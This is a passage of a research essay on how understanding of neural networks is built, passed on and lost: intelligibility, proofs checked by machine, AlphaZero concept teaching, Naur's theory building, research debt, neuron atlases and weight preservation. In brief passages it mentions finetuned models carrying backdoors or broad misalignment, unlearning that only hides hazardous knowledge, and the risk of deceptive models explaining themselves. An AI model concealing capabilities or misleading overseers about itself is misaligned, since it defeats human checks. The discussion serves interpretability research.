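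This is part of Thompson's reply to Lillicrap and Kording, who wanted any description of a network to be short enough for a person to take in. She answers that whether scientists find a theory intelligible depends on their skills and concepts, which change, so a theory that baffles one generation may be routine for the next. She also separates intelligibility from truth, since an explanation sent to Earth by aliens could be correct even if no human could follow it. But she accepts that an explanation must eventually make sense to some people to have any effect.

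Her reply is persuasive when the obstacle is a missing concept, as it was for the networks that multiply modulo a prime until someone reordered the numbers by exponent. It is less persuasive when the obstacle is the amount of information, as with the random telephone numbers in section 7, though a community could still divide up that list. A community would struggle most with a network in which everything depends on everything else, because however they divided the work, no one would have a part she could understand separately.

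Thompson also discusses what makes a community good at finding its own mistakes. She takes four conditions from the philosopher Helen Longino: recognised places to publish criticism, standards shared by critics and the people they criticise, a community that responds to criticism, and equal intellectual authority among qualified people. She also cites a computer simulation by Devezer and colleagues, in which a mixture of research approaches protected a scientific community from getting stuck with ineffective ones.

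Interpretability meets the first and third conditions fairly well. The disputes over modular addition took place in public, and later papers revised earlier claims. The second condition is harder to meet while researchers disagree about what an explanation should achieve. The fourth is harder still, because companies keep the weights of many of the most capable models private. Outsiders can repeat Anthropic's methods on open models, but they can't check a claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku by examining its activations.

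### Proofs that people trust before they grasp them

Mathematicians have often known that something is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases, and it caused a long controversy. The geometer William Thurston argued in his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof, which a long computer calculation did not help them do, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

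Thurston thought that the aim of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and proving theorems is one way to do it. He learned this partly from his own mistakes. Early in his career he proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and published them in the usual technical style. Within a few years most people had left the field. He came to think that they had wanted his ways of thinking more than his theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people how he thought about them, and many others proved results of their own.

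The gap that Thurston described matters more now that AI systems can settle major open questions in mathematics. If an AI system writes its proof in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof assistant can check every step before any mathematician has followed the argument. Mathematicians who rely on the check then know the theorem in Hardwig's vicarious sense, but they still have to find out why it is true and whether the ideas in the proof are useful elsewhere.

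A proof assistant can check that a mathematical proof is correct, but no program can check the claim that a neuron stands for Colorado, because "stands for Colorado" has no exact definition. The closest equivalent for networks is the compact proof described in section 7. Even there, a proof can give certainty without understanding. The brute-force proof gave the best guarantee but explained nothing, and some mathematicians felt that the four-colour proof explained nothing either.

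### Who understands what AI agents write down

Suppose AI agents like those of Tigges and colleagues wrote descriptions of every neuron in a large model, and most of them were accurate. There could be millions of descriptions, far more than anyone could read and remember.

The finished collection would be more like a reference library than someone who understands the network. By Boyd's account, it would meet the requirement that the explanation is represented somewhere, but a million stored sentences don't rely on one another or work towards a goal. It would also resemble the Composite Class, since each description might be right without anything connecting them. People could still learn a lot from it. An engineer who wanted to know why a model had named the wrong city could look up the few dozen neurons that mattered most to that answer and, with the right background, understand them from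 their descriptions.

Agents that answer questions using the collection would come closer to understanding. Delarivière's test applies to anything whose behaviour people can usefully explain in terms of beliefs and aims, so it doesn't exclude machines. A team of people and AI agents might pass an exam about the network that its human members would fail. But if the agents did all the work of connecting the descriptions, the humans would be like the students in one of Boyd's examples who put their names to a project that a classmate did alone. They rely on her but she doesn't rely on them, so Boyd says that only she understands.

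Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer to experts, but may reasonably refuse if an expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. These worries matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. Someone who can't check an AI system's account of a network is in the layperson's position, and the system may be describing itself or a closely related system. People therefore need to keep enough expertise to test a sample of the explanations, even if they can't read them all.

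### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

People may also be able to learn some of what a machine knows. Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones, and treated each direction as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions, which suggested that it was teachable. It also had to be more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games, which suggested that it might be new to people.

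Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first tried to find the best move in positions that strongly expressed some of the concepts. Next, they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero preferred. Finally, they tried new positions chosen to express the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct on new positions afterwards |
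|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved on positions they had not seen, so they could not have succeeded by memorising moves. However, the group was very small, and the fourth player's gain was equal to about one more correct answer out of 16. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles, or from learning to look for unusual moves in general.

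The experiment fits Boyd's claim about listeners with the right background. Nobody gave the grandmasters definitions of the concepts, and a beginner who saw the same moves would probably have learned very little. The experiment also shows that this kind of understanding can be limited. The players became better at anticipating AlphaZero's choices, which is one of the abilities understanding requires, but they did not learn how the network calculates them. Their success at choosing moves also does not show that they could explain the concepts to others, which they would need to do for the concepts to spread through a community.

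### New words for machine concepts

A concept that a machine has learned would be easier to discuss if it had a shared name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. They propose inventing words, both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want machines to learn. A good new word would be detailed enough to be useful and general enough to reuse, as ordinary technical terms are.

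The researchers tested the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word in its input as a list of numbers. For each new word, they trained only its list, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until including the word in a request had the effect they wanted. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

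Both of these words stand for things that people already understood, so the experiment shows only that people can teach a model a new word. Teaching people a word for a model's concept is harder. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would add nothing to chess players' understanding without examples from which they could learn to use it correctly in new positions. A familiar word such as "honesty" may also lead people to assume that a model's concept matches their own, which is a good reason to prefer an unfamiliar word.

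Been Kim, John Hewitt, Neel Nanda and colleagues suggest in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) that language models could do much of the teaching. They describe conversations in which a model infers what a person already understands and adapts its explanations to fit. The person can ask questions, try out an idea and have the model correct it. Such a model is closer to Zagzebski's good teacher than to a database of neuron descriptions, and it could help people with different backgrounds learn about the same network.

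Kim and colleagues accept that such conversations would give a less complete picture of the network than thorough inspection, and that they are a poor choice where the stakes are high and the model may be deceptive. They also expect the method to be hard to evaluate, because the person's responses are part of it. A reasonable test would ask people to predict the model's behaviour in new cases before and after the conversation, and compare their results with those of people who spent the same time just using the model. If the conversation made people more confident but no more accurate, it would have increased their sense of understanding without improving their ability to predict the model's behaviour.

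## Whether understanding can be preserved when people and models are replaced

Someone may learn a lot about a model by talking with it, but people change jobs and companies replace their models. To preserve that understanding, someone could keep the network's weights, keep records about the network, or make sure that some people still understand it. Doing one of these does not guarantee the others.

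Weights are the easiest to keep because they are just a file, about 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each. An archive can also keep records such as the training code, papers, neuron labels and attribution graphs. Understanding, by the test in section 1, is an ability to answer questions about changed cases, so it lasts only while someone has that ability. The weights and records could survive for a century, and there might still be nobody who could predict what removing a layer would do.

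### Programs whose makers have left

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) makes the best-known argument that records are not enough to preserve understanding. Its main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular machine. A new team had to extend an existing compiler to a slightly larger language and a different computer. They had the full code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the original team.

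In several major cases, the new team proposed changes that would have ruined the design and that ignored facilities the documents described at length. The original team noticed at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original team's advice. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but a jumble of additions had made it useless.

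Naur also describes a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories. The programmers who installed and repaired it had worked on it for years and could not think of any extra documentation that would help them. Groups at individual factories had full documentation but still regularly ran into trouble that these programmers could easily clear up.

Naur concludes that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds. A programmer who has the theory can say how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is written that way, and see how best to change it. On this view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and give useful results, and people discover that it is dead only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considers it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and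 would rather have a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

By these definitions, a trained network is dead from the start, even though it runs and is useful, because nobody ever had a theory of its weights. No such theory is lost when its makers leave. Naur's argument applies more directly to the training code and the many decisions behind it. A company could lose the theory of those in the way he describes, including the knowledge of why engineers left out certain data.

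People who study the weights are attempting what Naur called impossible, since they have to build a theory from the network alone. Research on modular addition shows that this is possible for small networks. Nanda and colleagues had no designer to ask, but they worked out an algorithm and confirmed it by altering the network. Naur also warned that a revived theory may differ from the original, but a network has no original theory, and researchers can test a new one by experiment.

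His claim seems too strong even for ordinary software, because it relies on a few cases from his own and others' experience, and the new team did finish its compiler. But researchers' theories about networks could be lost in the way he feared. If the people who worked out a circuit leave, their successors may read every paper about it and still misjudge which experiment to try next.

### Skills that nobody has written down

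MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply a similar argument to a technology that most people assume the world can't forget. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can. (Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes both definitions.)

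MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the difficult part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them to work on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them would have to repeat some of the inventing.

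Interpretability involves unwritten skills too. Someone who draws an attribution graph has to decide which features belong together and which are too dull to show, and notice when a label such as "sums that end in 5" is wrong. Papers report the results of these judgements much more fully than they explain how to make them.

Networks are far easier to practise on than nuclear weapons. Tests were the main product of the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1980s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, but the United States stopped testing in 1992. Anyone with a network's weights can still test guesses about it as often as they like, so a new generation could relearn most of the skills without much expense.

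A bigger danger may be that people stop practising because they no longer need to. AI agents already run experiments on neurons and describe the results, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. If researchers leave all this work to agents, they may lose the judgement they need to check it, much as weapons designers would lose theirs if they stopped designing.

### Research debt

Much knowledge also goes unwritten simply because writing it down well is hard work and brings little credit. Programmers call it technical debt when shortcuts save time now but create more work later. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) applies the idea to research, where debt builds up when people publish ideas without making them easy to understand.

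An explanation has one writer and many readers. Suppose each of 100 researchers writes a paper that takes a colleague two hours to understand. Each then spends 198 hours on the other 99 papers. If everyone spent 20 more hours on their own paper and this halved the reading time, each would save 99 hours of reading. In a field of ten people, the same 20 hours would save each person only nine, so the effort wouldn't be worthwhile. Newcomers will also read these papers, so clear writing is more valuable than it looks to the writers.

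Olah and Carter also say that some researchers have a much better developed version of an idea than the one they published. If they leave the field without sharing it, their successors have only the published version.

The online journal *Distill* published explanations and interactive diagrams as serious research, including "Zoom In" and the studies of curve detectors. In July 2021 its editors announced a break of a year or possibly much longer (Distill, 2021). They explained that they were volunteers, that they had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, and that several of them had burned out. They were also trying to mentor authors whose work they might then have to reject.

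The editors had also stopped believing in the idea behind the journal. They had hoped that publishing in a journal would earn academic credit for good explanations, but found that open-minded institutions gave credit wherever the work appeared and conservative ones still gave none. The main obstacle was the effort the articles took and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills they required. The editors now favoured self-publication for most articles.

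Much of the field publishes this way. Anthropic's interpretability team, for example, uses *Circuits Updates* to share early results, including minor points it will probably never turn into papers, and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. This makes public some of what would otherwise stay inside the company. But it does little to reduce research debt, because a newcomer still has to work out which results mattered.

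### Public atlases and private models

Researchers also keep knowledge in public atlases, where anyone can look up a neuron or feature. Tigges and colleagues published one with their study. The *Neuron Persona Library* is another, and covers all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. Its makers raised and then lowered each neuron's activation and prompted the model with "Who are you?" About 4% of the replies described the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as "I am a smallpox virus" when one neuron's activation was raised.

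The library's makers describe their method in enough detail for others to repeat it. They acknowledge that they used only one question and that an AI model wrote the labels, which no human has checked. When they reran 580 of the clear personas with the computations grouped differently, 536 appeared again.

Someone who inherited only the labels could easily misread them. The makers started with a push 1.25 times the typical size of the whole residual stream and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. A single neuron probably never adds nearly that much in normal use, so the smallpox answer is weak evidence of what that neuron normally does. Labels based on ordinary activity can also mislead, as with the "John" neuron in section 6.

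These atlases are possible because the weights of the models are public. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the weights of both models are private. An outsider who thinks of a better explanation for one of those circuits can test it only against the experiments that Anthropic chose to publish.

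### A conclusion passed on from one example

A field can inherit a mistake, as it did with the circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata found the circuit in 2019, and Cammarata says he never saw another like it. By his account, this circuit and the cat-and-car neuron convinced much of the field, including him, that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. He now thinks they misread the circuit, since no later neuron uses the mixture (section 6).

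InceptionV1's weights were public the whole time, so anyone could have looked for a neuron that reads the mixture. A second example was also worth looking for, since one circuit can't show how common a phenomenon is. Cammarata first described the explanation he now prefers in a section of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper, and he says that people forgot about it.

Researchers were persuaded of superposition by the toy models and the low scores for neurons in language models, as well as by this one circuit. Cammarata's new reading also needs checking by people who wrote neither account.

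Still, the episode supports a weaker version of Naur's claim. The weights made a correction possible, but it came from one of the people who had originally studied the circuit. The episode also shows that keeping the original people isn't enough, because Cammarata himself believed the first interpretation for years.

### Whether an explanation outlives its model

Even a correct explanation of a model may be of little use once that model is replaced, unless other models work the same way. "Zoom In" offered evidence that they do, but only for a few simple features.

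Later evidence suggests that individual neurons seldom recur exactly from one model to another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random starting weights. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. The figure depends on how close a match must be to count, but a catalogue of one model's neurons would be a poor guide to the others.

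Two networks can have similarities that don't show up when their neurons are compared directly. Henry (2026), in *The Weights Already Know*, trained 1,569 small networks to classify data. When two of them learned the same task from different random starts, the main directions in their activations overlapped no more than expected by chance. After Henry rotated one network's activations to match the other's as closely as possible, the overlap in the early layers was 0.99.

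The deep linear networks in section 3 differ from one another by the same kind of rotation. For such networks, a description of the pattern across many neurons would remain valid longer than any list of neuron labels. However, Henry's networks were small and their tasks simple, and the 0.99 figure applies only to early layers.

Developers often make a new model by finetuning an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Their finetuned models included some with backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) and some that had become broadly misaligned. They found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining, the long first stage of training, as researchers had suspected for some time. If this holds generally, many labels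 will remain useful after finetuning, and people can concentrate on what has changed.

The same study gives a practical reason to keep the old labels. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge but leave it in the network. Someone who knew only how the finetuned model behaved might think the knowledge was gone.

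But a reused part can take on a new role. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* studies backtracking, in which a model gives up on a line of reasoning and tries another. A direction taken from the original Llama-3.1-8B increases backtracking in a version finetuned for reasoning, but not in the original model. Someone who had studied that direction only in the original could not have known what it would do after finetuning. Her description would have helped her decide where to look in the finetuned model, but it would not have explained what the direction does there.

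But models change quickly. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025, 14 months after Templeton and colleagues published its features. When Lindsey described his team's new priorities in December 2026, the company's concerns were about Claude Mythos 5.2. The Chinchilla study in section 4 took months to explain how that model did one task. At that rate, researchers could explain only a handful of a model's abilities before its developer replaced it. Developers also rarely disclose how much of a new model comes from an old one, so outsiders can't tell how much of the earlier work still applies.

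### Whether principles and methods last longer

People who share Lillicrap and Kording's view can take this as a reason to study training instead, since its principles should outlast facts about one network. There is good evidence that they do. The formulas that Saxe and colleagues published in 2013 are still correct. McCoy's percentages for GPT-4 are out of date, but o1 still showed the bias towards likely text that he predicted.

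Henry found a similar regularity in networks trained to sort inputs into classes. When there are C classes, the first layer of the trained network has exactly C − 1 significant dimensions. The centres of the classes span that many, just as three points span a plane. This was true of all 240 networks Henry checked, and networks trained on handwritten digits came close. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it to a similar network that hasn't been trained yet.

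General rules can fail too. Before running the experiment, Henry also predicted how many classes a network of a given width could learn. The rule failed at a width of 64 because the limit also depends on how long the network trains. One network with a width of 512 could not learn 64 classes in the original training time, but it got most of the way there with ten times as many steps. A principle of training is durable only if people know the conditions under which it holds, and developers keep changing those conditions. Even if a principle were durable, people could not use it to tell whether a particular model still has knowledge that its makers tried to remove.

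Methods may be the most useful thing to pass on. Other groups have applied attribution graphs to open models, and inneratom-ai repeated Tigges and colleagues' test on 23 models to see which results held beyond the first model. If agents can label a new model quickly and accurately, losing the labels of an old one won't matter much. People would still need to know how to test the labels, and they can practise on old models whose circuits are well understood.

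### Keeping the weights of retired models

Researchers can continue to study old models only if someone keeps them. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly because researchers still have much to learn from past models. Publishing weights also protects them, because anyone can make a copy and no single company's failure would destroy every copy.

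A promise to keep a model's weights is useful because nobody can recreate a lost model exactly without repeating its whole training run. But the promise doesn't give outsiders access, so they couldn't use it to check the published claims about Claude 3 Sonnet. It also doesn't cover what happens if the company closes. Researchers who want to continue earlier work need the model, the feature labels, the sparse autoencoder or transcoder that defined those features, and software that can still run both networks.

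The final weights also don't show how the network developed. Cammarata's study of how neurons take on new functions and Nanda and colleagues' study of grokking both relied on observing networks during training. Repeating such studies on a retired model would require copies of its weights from many points in training. For a model with 8 billion weights, 1,000 copies would take up about 16 terabytes. That much storage is affordable, but someone has to save the copies during training.
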